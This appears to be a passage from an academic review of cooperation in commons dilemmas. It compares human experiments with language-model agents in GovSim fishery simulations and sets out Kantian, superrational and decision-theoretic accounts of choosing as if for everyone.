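Patience doesn't guarantee restraint outside the laboratory either. Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues measured how strongly small-scale fishers in Zanzibar preferred money now to money later. The more impatient fishers caught less, partly because they had invested less in the means to fish. People who care about the future may leave fish for next year, but they may also buy a better boat so they can catch more.

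Reflection therefore probably helps more with a renewable resource than in a one-shot game, where it seems to do nothing or to reduce cooperation slightly. The direct evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 120 students. Long-run payoffs alone may not make reflection helpful, since Rand's 2016 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from deliberation in games where cooperation could pay off later. The need to work out how a renewable resource will change may matter more.

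### How far the parallel goes

At first sight, reasoning helps both people and models preserve a renewable resource but lowers their contributions in one-shot games.

However, the effect was much larger in GPT-4o, whose contributions fell by 63 percentage points with 15 reasoning steps, compared with pooled human estimates of 1 to 3 points. Only Claude's drop, at 6 points, was close to the human range. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a drop as large as GPT-4o's.

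Even a close match between people and models wouldn't show that both cooperate less for the same reason. A patient, selfish agent that trusts the others could show the same pattern just by getting better at working out payoffs, with no cooperative habit for deliberation to override.

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn to cooperate because others repay them. GPT-4o's quick answers come from human writing and its developer's training, and it may instead contribute because that training rewarded agreeable answers. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o took about 2 seconds to respond and o1 took about 26. This difference isn't evidence that GPT-4o relies on intuition, because a model that writes more text before answering normally takes longer, whether or not it is resisting an impulse. Li and Shirado also caution that AI doesn't necessarily follow human patterns of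 thought.

To test for a shared cause, researchers could train some copies of a model in settings that reward cooperation and others in settings that don't. If the hypothesis is right, this training should change the copies' quick answers in a one-shot game more than their considered ones. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out imitation. The 2012 result is well known, so a model may have learned from text about it that people give spontaneously and become greedier when they calculate.

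## The prompt "what if everyone did that?"

Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Unlike an instruction to think longer, it gives an agent a specific question to consider. People raise this question about small acts such as picking flowers in a public park or skipping an election. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it affects what people consider wrong. Four years later, Kleiman-Weiner and the rest of the GovSim team tried a version on language models, but their prompt also told the agents how much they could safely take.

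### A fishing hook that harms nobody

Suppose a more powerful fishing hook goes on sale in a lakeside town. One person can use it to catch more fish without reducing anyone else's catch, but if many people use it, the fish die out. Levine and colleagues call this a threshold problem, because the hook does no harm until the number of users passes a certain point, and then everyone suffers.

Although the actual consequences of a single hook give no reason to object to it, someone who universalizes does object, because the fishery would collapse if everyone felt free to use one and enough people wanted to.

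Most wrongs don't have this structure. Each armed robbery does about as much harm as the last, so people can see why one is wrong without imagining many. Driving on the wrong side of the road is dangerous because everyone else drives on the other side. Levine and colleagues think it would be odd to explain why either act is wrong by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They don't claim that universalization is the only way people make moral judgments, or even the main one.

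Taken literally, the question would also make it wrong to be a dentist, since a society of only dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, but few people want to. The judgment therefore depends on the number of "interested parties", the people who would act if they thought it permissible. Using a hook can be wrong in a town where everybody wants one, even if it would be acceptable where nobody else does.

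Their model gives the probability that a person judges the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>τ(U(0) − U(n<sub>i</sub>)) + β</sup>),

where U(n) is the welfare of the whole group when n people act and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of interested parties. The formula compares a world in which nobody feels free to act with one in which all the interested parties do. The larger the loss in the second world, the lower the probability. τ sets how much that loss matters, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are equally good.

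Levine and colleagues also considered other accounts of moral judgment, which make different predictions. In their story, a man called John wants to use the hook. In one version, 19 other people also want to use it but have decided not to.

| Account | What people ask about John's hook | Prediction when 19 others want the hook but won't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What will it actually do? | Acceptable, because one hook does no harm |
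| Pessimistic outcomes | What will it do if everyone who wants a hook gives in? | Acceptable, because the fish are doomed anyway |
| Rules | Does the town ban it? | Acceptable, because there is no ban |
| Norms | Do other people think it wrong? | Less acceptable, whether or not the hooks could harm the fish |
| Universalization | What if everyone felt free to use one? | Less acceptable, but only if that many hooks would harm the fish |

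### What people thought of John

In the main experiment, 608 participants read a story about 20 vacationers fishing at a lake, or a similar one about people gathering mushrooms or clams, hunting birds, or trapping rabbits. In the fishing story, using fewer than three of the new hooks would do no damage, but using more than seven would certainly wipe out the fish by the end of the summer. John asks each of the others about the hook. In one version, none of them is interested because they have enough fish and like a leisurely pace. In the other, they would all like to catch more but have decided against using the hook out of concern for the fish.

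In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it does no harm. Even so, 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use it if the others weren't interested, but only 44% did if they were interested.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the town disapproved of the hook. A second experiment, with 250 people, tested this. Here all the others refrained because they were committed to traditional fishing, and they knew of no danger to the fish. John's hook was acceptable to 51% of participants when too many hooks would have destroyed the fish population, and to 93% when no number of hooks could do so. The town's disapproval can't explain this difference, because the others behaved the same way in both versions.

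Levine and colleagues also asked whose welfare people consider when they universalize. In their scenario, John owns a tour boat and could earn more by using a new motor oil. If the fishermen all used the oil too, it would kill the fish, but John would lose nothing. Even so, 42% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the oil when the fishermen were interested in it, compared with 71% when they weren't. So people who universalize seem to consider what would happen to everyone, including those whose interests differ from the actor's. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* likens this to working out what all the members of a community could agree to.

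### People who don't universalize

In another experiment, each participant judged John's hook six times, with the number of interested parties ranging from none to 19. Some participants were told that the damage began at 4 hooks, and others at 10. The hook was acceptable every time to 55% of participants and never acceptable to 18%. Only 27% changed their answers with the number of interested parties. Among that 27%, approval fell mainly where the number of interested parties reached the level at which damage began, as the model predicts.

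The two earlier experiments give similar estimates, with 32% to 35% of participants apparently universalizing. So even in stories written to encourage universalizing, only about a third of people or fewer clearly did it. A single curve from the formula could reproduce the main experiment's averages, with β at about −1.15 and the collapse adding about 1.39 to the exponent. But that curve would describe few participants, since most gave the same answer whatever the others wanted.

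More people accept universalization as an explanation than use it. When Levine and colleagues asked why acts like taking more fish than is sustainable are wrong, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing reason in 77% of responses. They accepted harm to someone as a reason in only 20%. But they also accepted the universalizing reason in 52% of responses about acts like hitting a person, where it adds little. People may agree with it because it is nearly always true of bad behavior.

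The ability seems to develop early. MIT News reported that children as young as four could use this kind of reasoning to judge right and wrong. But these experiments measured how participants judged somebody else. Those who disapproved of John's hook didn't have to give up any fish themselves, so the results don't show how much they would have taken from a real lake.

### How the question applies to GovSim

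GovSim's lake is a threshold problem, where one agent can take extra without harm, only if the other agents take less than their sustainable share. If the other four take 10 tons each from a full lake, the fifth can take 10 without shrinking it, and each further ton leaves the lake two tons smaller next month. An agent with an ordinary concern for consequences would therefore object to overfishing without imagining everyone doing it. But if the other four take only 5 tons each, the fifth can take 30 and the lake still refills. Universalization and forecasting would lead an agent to different catches only in cases like this.

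Universalization could still help in the standard game by making the forecast much simpler. An agent can assume that everyone takes the same amount as it does, rather than guess what the other four will take, so it only has to find the equal share that lets the lake refill. It must still know how fast the fish breed and do the arithmetic correctly. A model that can't do this won't gain much from the question alone.

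### One sentence in the agents' memory

Piatti and colleagues hoped that universalization would make the long-term effects of collective action more salient to the agents. Their program added a statement to each agent's memory that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone fished more than F tons. The agents didn't have to ask the question themselves. The paper defines F as the sustainability threshold for the whole group, which is 50 tons on a full lake. But the published example for the pollution scenario uses the condition "if each factory owner produces more than 10 widgets", and 10 is one agent's share. The fishery prompt presumably used the share too, since five agents can't each take more than 50 tons from a lake that holds 100. An agent on a full lake therefore had the right answer, 10, in its memory when the program asked how much it wanted to catch.

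Piatti and colleagues tested this prompt on 14 models from 2024 and earlier, leaving out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost. They also excluded two combinations of model and scenario that already lasted the full twelve months. In the remaining 40, average survival rose by 4 months, each agent's total harvest by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. The average gain in survival was about 6 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario.

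The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives survival in months, first without the sentence and then with it.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
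| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The strangest case is Llama-3-70B, which the sentence took from immediate collapse to full survival in the fishery and pollution scenarios but did not help in the pasture. The extra step of converting flocks into grass can't fully explain this, because the pollution scenario has a similar step. Claude 3 Haiku had the opposite pattern, doing well in the pasture and badly with pollution. So a model could be given the sustainable quantity and still fail to use it or misapply it, depending on the scenario.

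Piatti and colleagues ran each combination only five times and set the models to always choose the most likely next word. Runs under this setting tend to resemble one another, so five of them provide less information than five independent trials. Still, the gains are too large and occur in too many models to be chance.

### The fishery again, a year later

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery with several of the same models and four others, mostly with three runs each.

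| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Tons per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
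| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 |

(The text of the paper describes the two Qwen models the other way round, with the smaller one improving and the larger one failing. The table above follows the paper's own tables.)

GPT-4o-mini's agents went from emptying the lake in the first month to taking exactly 10 tons each per month all year. That is the best possible result, and 10 tons is also the figure given in the prompt. The Llama-3 agents survived too, but caught only 66 to 74 tons each over the year. They may have treated 10 tons as a ceiling and stayed well below it, or sometimes exceeded it and then had to let the fish recover.

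GPT-4o's result is more informative, although its survival time didn't change. Its agents were already fishing cautiously enough to keep the fish from running out. With the sentence added to the prompt, each agent's total for the year rose from 71 tons to 116. A cautious agent has an obvious reason to fish more if it learns that 10 tons is safe, but not if it is only asked to consider everyone else.

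### The number and the principle

This raises the most serious objection to the experiment, which is that the program did the universalizing for the agents. Piatti and colleagues credit the gains to the agents' use of universalization, but the program calculated what would happen if everyone took the same amount, found the largest safe catch and gave the agents the result. Simply telling the agents a catch limit might have worked just as well.

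Silverio et al. confirmed with newer small models that the prompt helps, but they credit most of the benefit to the number in the prompt rather than the principle. They also tested prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

The age of the model also seems to matter. In their replication, van Erven and colleagues used universalization prompts with different levels of abstraction. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implicit. This would be expected if older models mainly lacked the number, since a model that can calculate the 10-ton limit from the rules doesn't need it stated in the prompt.

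The models that failed with the sentence are weak evidence for the principle. They show that having the number isn't always enough, since Llama-2-13B presumably had the correct figure in its memory and still emptied the lake. But the sentence also prompted it to picture everyone overfishing, so the failure counts equally against both explanations.

The number may also have taken the place of discussion in coordinating the first harvest, which comes before the agents can talk. The sentence gave all five agents the same number. No agent learned that the others had received it too, but five copies of one model are likely to respond to it similarly.

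Wording without a number may also change what models do, as it seemed to when the public goods game was described to o1-mini as a community project. The most cooperative choice in that game is obvious, because an agent can contribute everything it has. On the lake, a well-meaning agent still has to work out how much to take. Ethical prompts may therefore have more effect when an agent already knows how to cooperate, while numbers may help more when it still has to work that out.

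### Choosing without knowing which fisherman you are

Van Erven and colleagues also tested the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. In it, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have. An agent on the lake would choose everyone's catches without knowing which of the five fishermen it would be.

Suppose that one fisherman grabs 60 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each. The grabber gains at the others' expense, and the fishing then ends. From behind the veil, the agent has one chance in five of being the grabber and four in five of being someone else, so it expects

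(60 + 4 × 10)/5 = 20 tons.

If everyone instead takes 10 tons a month, each fisherman's catch is worth 10/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor. Restraint is better when

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 20, so when γ ≥ 1/2.

Without the veil, the agent holds back only if its γ is at least 5/6. The veil makes restraint attractive to much less patient agents because it removes the advantage of being the one who grabs. Universalization leads to the same threshold as the veil, because if all five agents try to grab the whole lake, each gets 20 tons and the fishing ends.

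The veil of ignorance and universalization give different answers when agents have different roles, such as John on his tour boat and the fishermen around him. From behind the veil, John would have to consider that he might be one of the fishermen. If he asked only how everyone using the oil would affect him, he would find no objection. In the standard GovSim game all five agents have the same role, so the veil adds little to universalization. Like the bare question, it also leaves the agent to work out that 10 tons is sustainable.

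### Experiments that would separate them

The simplest way to isolate the principle would be to vary the question and the number separately. Some agents would get neither, some only the number, some only the question, and some both. The question would be an instruction to consider what would happen if all five took the catch they had in mind. If it helps by itself, agents that get only the question should do better than agents that get neither. The agents that get neither should still get an equally long instruction to check their answer, since extra thinking could help whatever its subject.

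A different number in the prompt would make the test more informative. Experimenters could tell the agents that "if everyone takes more than 14 tons, the lake will shrink" without lying, because the lake shrinks whenever everyone takes more than 10. But 14 tons isn't safe. If five agents take 14 tons each, they leave 30, which grow back to only 60. A model that treats the number in its prompt as a limit would take 14 tons, while one that works out what would happen if everyone did so would reject that catch.

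Neither test would separate universalization from good forecasting, since either method would lead an agent to take 10 tons when the others are likely to fish as it does. To separate them, researchers could adapt John's story by telling one agent that the other four will take 5 tons each whatever it does. In one version, the others want no more than that. In the other, each would like 30 tons but holds back for the sake of the lake.

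An agent that only forecasts can take 30 tons in both versions, because the lake still refills. An agent that universalizes in Levine and colleagues' sense can take 30 tons in the first but not in the second, where five catches of 30 would come to 150 tons. An agent might also hold back in the second version just to copy the others, so the experiment would need another version in which no amount of fishing harms the lake. Levine and colleagues used the same check with people.

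### Whether the objection matters

Supporters of the original result can reply that the purpose of universalization is to make consequences salient. Piatti and colleagues proposed it for that purpose and never claimed that it would make the agents more virtuous. On this view, it is a mistake to credit the number but not the principle that produced it.

The reply works as a defense of the prompt, since someone who wants agents to stop overfishing has no reason to care which half of the sentence changed their behavior. It is a weaker defense of universalization as a decision procedure, because the agents only had to accept the answer. An agent that depends on being given the number also needs someone who knows the state of the resource and how fast it regrows. GovSim's program has exact values for both, but people who manage real fisheries have to estimate them. An agent that had learned to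 ask the question for itself could apply it to a new resource, although the accuracy of its answer would depend on how well it estimated regrowth.

The standard lake is probably too easy to show whether the question helps current models. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 119 tons each without the sentence and 120 with it, which left almost nothing to improve. A better test would be a lake that strong models still mismanage, such as the 2026 version in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, whose capacity slowly shrinks. Those agents couldn't use a monthly catch limit to work out how much to save for the lean months, so they would have to consider what would happen if everyone followed the same plan until the end.

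## Theories on which an agent chooses as if for everyone

An agent may understand that the lake would be empty if all five fishermen took 20 tons each, but object that it controls only its own catch. Several theories try to explain why a rational agent might still pick the action it would want everyone to pick. The economist John Roemer treats this as a way of cooperating that is open to people who trust one another. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that even selfish strangers should choose this way if they are rational.

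### The harvest each agent would like all to take

Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, starts with games in which every player is in the same position. Each player asks which strategy it would like everyone to play, then plays it. The common action x is a simple Kantian equilibrium if it maximizes

V(x, x, …, x),

which is one player's payoff when all of them choose x. Players consider only their own payoffs, so they don't have to care about each other.

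In the one-season commons, an agent that harvests x earns x(a − bX), where X is the group's total. If all N agents harvest x, the total is Nx and each earns

x(a − bNx).

This is largest where a − 2bNx = 0, so each agent takes

x = a/(2bN).

The total Kantian harvest is a/(2b), which is the joint optimum. In the Nash equilibrium, N selfish agents would each take a/(b(N + 1)). The laboratory game has eight players, with a = 18 and b = 0.25. Each player earns 40.5 if all take the Kantian harvest of 4.5 units, and 16 if all take the Nash harvest of 8.

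Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if the game is strictly monotone. Pareto-efficient means that no other set of actions would make one player better off without making another worse off. A game is strictly monotone if a player always loses when others do more, as in a fishery, or always gains, as in a public goods game.

The proof for the fishery starts by supposing that some other set of harvests left nobody worse off than the Kantian one and made somebody better off. The agent that takes least in that alternative would do better still if the others all cut back to its level, because it gains whenever others take less. It would then prefer that common harvest to the Kantian one. But the Kantian harvest was already the common harvest it liked best, so no such alternative can exist.

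A group of altruists, each trying to maximize the group's total payoff, would also take 4.5 units each. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) stresses that his agents want the same things as selfish ones but choose differently. His later paper gives recycling as an example. Many people recycle although nobody would notice or punish them if they didn't, and one person's trash makes almost no difference to the environment. Roemer thinks they do what they would like everyone to do.

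He accepts the Nash equilibrium as the rational solution between complete strangers who meet once. People need some reason to trust that others will also choose as if for everyone, such as past experience or a social convention. His theory therefore explains how an agent could cooperate once it trusts the others, but not why it would start while it doubts them.

### Fishers who differ

Roemer's simple question breaks down when the agents differ. Take two fishers who share a lake, where fisher i puts in effort x<sub>i</sub> and earns

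x<sub>i</sub>(16 − X) − k<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>²/2.

X is their combined effort and k<sub>i</sub> measures how tiring the work is for fisher i. If k is 1 for the first fisher and 2 for the second, the first would like both of them to put in 3.2 units of effort, while the second would prefer about 2.7. If each acts on its own answer, they put in different amounts of effort and neither gets the outcome it wanted.

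Roemer's solution is to ask about changes instead. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no fisher would like everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same factor. For these two, that requires

16 − 2X = k<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>,

which gives efforts of 4 and 2. If both fishers multiplied these efforts by r, the first would earn 64r − 32r² and the second 32r − 16r². Both are largest at r = 1, so neither wants a change that applies to everyone. The first fisher would still gain by working harder alone, and at the Nash equilibrium the two put in about 4.4 and 2.9. Their combined payoff is 48 at the Kantian efforts and about 45.5 at the Nash ones.

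If the fishers instead pool their catch and split it equally, each is tempted to work less and rely on the other, and at the Nash equilibrium they put in efforts of only 3.2 and 1.6. Here Roemer uses an additive version, in which no fisher would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount of effort. This version gives the efficient efforts of 4 and 2, which the multiplicative version generally wouldn't.

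An agent that wants to choose as if for everyone therefore has to know how the group divides its catch before it can choose the right question. Roemer shows that questions of this kind reliably produce efficient results only if the group divides the catch in proportion to effort, equally, or by some mixture of the two. He considers the simple question natural, but not the multiplicative and additive ones, which he says a fishing community could adopt on advice.

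### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Hofstadter described asking twenty friends to choose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect). He used each person's choice in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would earn $95. Hofstadter told his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, without consulting anyone.

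Five of the first seven answers Hofstadter reports were D, for defect. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice because he wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that his answer wouldn't affect anybody else's. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and it came up for cooperating.

Hofstadter thought that most of them had missed a step. Two students in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles the dilemma, it must also give every rational player the same answer, so either all of them choose C or all choose D. Each player earns more if all choose C than if all choose D, so a rational player should choose C. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational.

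The argument has a gap between its last two steps. A player who thinks reason recommends D can agree that all rational players will choose alike, and so expect to earn $19. To choose C, the player has to treat the shared answer as still open and pick the better one. Decision theories disagree about whether an agent may do this.

### One harvest under three decision theories

Suppose eight copies of one program share the one-season commons. Each must take either 4.5 or 8 units. They choose at the same time, can't communicate and care only about their own payoffs. The table shows what one copy earns.

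| Its own harvest | If the other seven take 4.5 | If the other seven take 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 units | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| 8 units | 65 | 16 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice would cause. Its harvest doesn't change what the other copies take, so the agent treats their harvests as fixed, even though it doesn't know them. Taking 8 units gives it a higher payoff in both columns, and also when some copies take 4.5 and others take 8. All eight copies reason this way, so they each take 8 and earn 16.

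Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, including what similar agents do. It compares the payoff it should expect if it takes 4.5 with the payoff if it takes 8. If it is sure the other copies will match its choice, those payoffs are 40.5 and 16, so it takes 4.5.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that several agents may be running. The agent asks which output would have the best results if every agent running the procedure produced it. The agent also compares 40.5 with 16 and takes 4.5. Bharadwaj and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this reasoning for a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The reasoning ends with "this course of reasoning hereby concludes cooperate".

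Evidential and functional decision theory agree about exact copies but can disagree about agents that merely behave alike. Suppose eight different programs all tend to fish more when fuel is cheap, and one of them can't see the fuel price. That program might hold back under evidential decision theory, because a small catch would suggest that fuel is expensive and the others are fishing less. It would have no such reason under functional decision theory, because its procedure doesn't produce the others' choices.

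Martin Gardner, another of Hofstadter's friends, compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem before he defected "with a sigh of regret". In that problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A highly reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box, but only if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Fourny (2017) links taking both boxes to the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium, in which an agent's choice is independent of what has already happened. Taking one box corresponds to the kind of reasoning Hofstadter favored.

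An agent that follows causal decision theory can have reason not to overfish. On GovSim's lake, a patient agent that expects the other four to take 10 tons whatever it does should also take 10, because its own catch affects next month's stock. The three theories recommend different catches when the agent's only reason to hold back is what its restraint would imply about the other agents.

### Whether restraint has to cause anything

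Nagel is right that his choice wouldn't change anyone else's, and critics of Kantian reasoning have built on this point. One critic called such reasoning "voodoo causation". Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, cites Jon Elster's charge that it is a form of magical thinking, because people act as if they could control things beyond their influence.

In a passage that *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes, Hofstadter describes his argument as a statement of faith that reasoning is universal and "not an endorsement of any mystical kind of causality". The two schoolchildren don't influence each other either.

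His friends' answers are a problem for this reply, because they were bright people who received the same letter and still disagreed. Hofstadter can say that the defectors reasoned badly, but then his premise holds only for ideal reasoners and gives little guidance to someone whose partners may be ordinary people. The premise is more plausible for AI agents. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that agents can share the same source code, in which case it can hold literally.

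Even with exact copies, a defender of causal decision theory can argue that each copy would have earned more by taking 8 units, given what the others did. Defenders of the other two theories can answer that agents that reason causally end up with 16, while agents that follow their theories end up with 40.5. Both sides have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether being rational means choosing the best act, given everything the agent can't change, or reasoning in the way that has the best results.

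A developer who writes one program for all eight agents doesn't have to settle this, because the developer's choice causes all eight harvests. Even causal decision theory then recommends a program that takes 4.5, provided that nobody else is fishing.

In Roemer's theory, the agent follows a moral rule and trusts others to follow it too. This avoids the objection in a different way, because the agent doesn't have to believe that its choice reveals or controls anything. Istrate likewise treats universalization as something people do, and as worth studying whether or not it is justified.

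### How alike the agents must be

Real agents are rarely perfect copies. Suppose that an agent using evidential decision theory thinks each of the other seven will match its choice with probability q. It expects about 12.9 + 27.6q from taking 4.5 units and 65 − 49q from taking 8. Restraint is better when

12.9 + 27.6q ≥ 65 − 49q,

so when q is at least 0.68. At 0.5, its choice would tell it nothing about theirs. The agents therefore don't need to be identical for restraint to pay, but a slight resemblance isn't enough.

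Under functional decision theory, the agent's choice depends on how many of the other seven agents run the same procedure. If three do and the other four will take 4.5 anyway, the agent should take 8, because the four agents that share the procedure then earn 44 each rather than 40.5. If four of the seven do, taking 8 would earn each agent that shares the procedure only 37, so they should take 4.5. But if the agents outside the procedure will take 8 anyway, one other copy is enough to make taking 4.5 the better choice, because taking more gains less when others are already taking a lot. The two copies then earn 16.9 each by taking 4.5 and 16 each by taking 8.

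GovSim's five agents usually run on the same model, which makes them much more alike than Hofstadter's friends. They have different names and memories, though, and their answers may depend on random sampling. Suppose a model is known to hold back in 60% of its answers to a given prompt, and each copy samples its answer independently. One copy's answer then adds no evidence about the others'. An agent that knew this and used evidential decision theory would have no reason to hold back, even among copies of itself. An agent using functional decision theory could still look for the rate that would be best for all of them.

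Researchers have begun to test which of these theories language models favor. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues asked models some questions that all decision theorists would answer the same way and others on which the theories disagree. The models' attitudes varied considerably, but those that did better on the first kind tended to lean towards evidential decision theory on the second. The questions measured what models of 2024 said about hypothetical cases, not how much a model would take from a shared resource or whether it would treat four other fishermen as copies of itself without being told.

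### Universalizing to a degree

An agent might also give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike without letting that decide everything. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe such an agent as *homo moralis*. It maximizes

(1 − κ) × (its actual payoff) + κ × (its payoff if everyone did the same),

where κ, its degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 it is selfish, and at 1 it chooses as Roemer's simple question recommends. In the one-season commons, if all N agents have the same κ, each takes

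x = a/(b(N + 1 + κ(N − 1))).

With eight agents and κ = 1/2, this comes to 5.76 units each and a payoff of about 37.3. Half-moral agents therefore get almost nine-tenths of the possible gain over the Nash payoff of 16.

Alger and Weibull derive this preference from evolution. According to the summary in Grillo (2026), *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, *homo moralis* has the only stable preferences when agents can't observe one another's type but meet their own type more often than they would by chance. A trait that makes agents restrain themselves can then survive, because agents who have it often benefit from the restraint of others who share it.

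The formula would also fit a selfish agent that believes that everyone will copy it with probability κ, and that otherwise its choice is unrelated to theirs. This agent and *Homo moralis* would take the same amount as long as neither knew what the others had done. Once the selfish agent learned whether the others had copied it, it would have no further reason to hold back. *Homo moralis* would still give weight to the imagined case in which everyone acts as it does, because that weight reflects a preference, not a prediction. An experimenter could tell the two apart by letting some agents see the others' catches before choosing.

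### What counts as the same action

"Everyone does the same" can mean different things, depending on how an action is measured. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, give an example with two countries that cut pollution. Both benefit from the total reduction, but each pays for its own cuts, and one can cut more cheaply than the other. To universalize its choice, each country could ask either whether it would like both to increase their cuts by 5% or whether it would like both to increase their spending on cuts by 5%.

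| How the countries choose | First country's cut | Second country's cut | First country's payoff | Second country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.61 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Universalizing the cut | 2.15 | 1.56 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Universalizing the spending | 2.23 | 1.46 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Unlike the Nash equilibrium, the Kantian result depends on whether the countries think in terms of pollution or money, and they have opposite interests in which description to use. According to Sloev and Lianos, the economist Itai Sher objected in 2020 that Roemer's theory therefore needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions. Roemer agreed that the description matters but replied that choosing it is part of the moral reasoning. That is a fair reply, but it means two agents who sincerely universalize can still disagree about who should bear the cost, and the theory doesn't determine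 which of them is right.

The zero point of the scale also matters. In an earlier note, *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), Sloev and Lianos let Kantian agents universalize only what they contribute beyond the Nash level. Two such agents still reach the efficient outcome, but one paired with a selfish agent contributes no more than its partner. *Moral Geometry* (2026) points out that a Kantian agent facing a selfish one could choose its scale strategically, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a moral rule.

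None of this affects five identical fishermen on GovSim's lake, who would settle on the same catch whether they thought in tons of fish or hours of work. Sloev and Lianos show that how the choice is described makes no difference if all the agents are in the same position, act alike and switch to the new measure together.

Identical agents can also face ambiguity over whether they should all take the same action or all choose at random with the same probabilities. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, twenty people can each enter for a billion-dollar prize, but someone wins only if exactly one person enters, so they all get nothing if they all take the same action. Istrate shows that each should enter with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

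Players can sometimes earn more by randomizing than by always cooperating. Suppose that two players get 0 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player −5. If both cooperate with a probability of about 64%, they earn almost 0.9 each on average instead of 0. Roemer derives the general formula for such cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues accordingly say that their version of the equilibrium is efficient only among choices that don't involve randomizing.

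### Making sure that everyone gains

An efficient outcome can still leave somebody worse off than selfishness would. In the example of two fishers with different costs, the second earns 16 at the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium but would earn about 16.9 at the Nash equilibrium. It has a good reason to refuse the Kantian outcome, although the pair as a whole earns more there.

Grillo gives a similar example with a public good. One player has an income of 1 and the other has 3, and each player's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income that player keeps. At the Nash equilibrium, the poorer player contributes nothing and the richer one contributes 1.5, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. At the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, each contributes half its income, and the payoffs are 1 and 3. The poorer player loses a third of its payoff by cooperating, even though giving the same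 share of income sounds fair.

Grillo solves this by comparing results instead of actions. Players count as acting alike if their choices together give everyone the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player then chooses the best action for itself, assuming the others will act alike in this sense. In the public goods example, the players contribute about 0.19 and 1.81 and earn 1.625 and 2.375, so each gains 0.125. Under the same rule, the two fishers would put in roughly 3.6 and 2.4 units of effort, and each would gain a little over 1.

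Under this rule, no player can end up worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, because the players consider only outcomes that give them all the same gain over it and choose the largest gain available. Grillo's proof that the result is also efficient requires some technical conditions on which payoffs are possible. The game must also have one Nash equilibrium that stands out as the starting point. GovSim's lake may not have one, because patient agents can be in equilibrium both when they all take 10 tons and when they all take everything they can.

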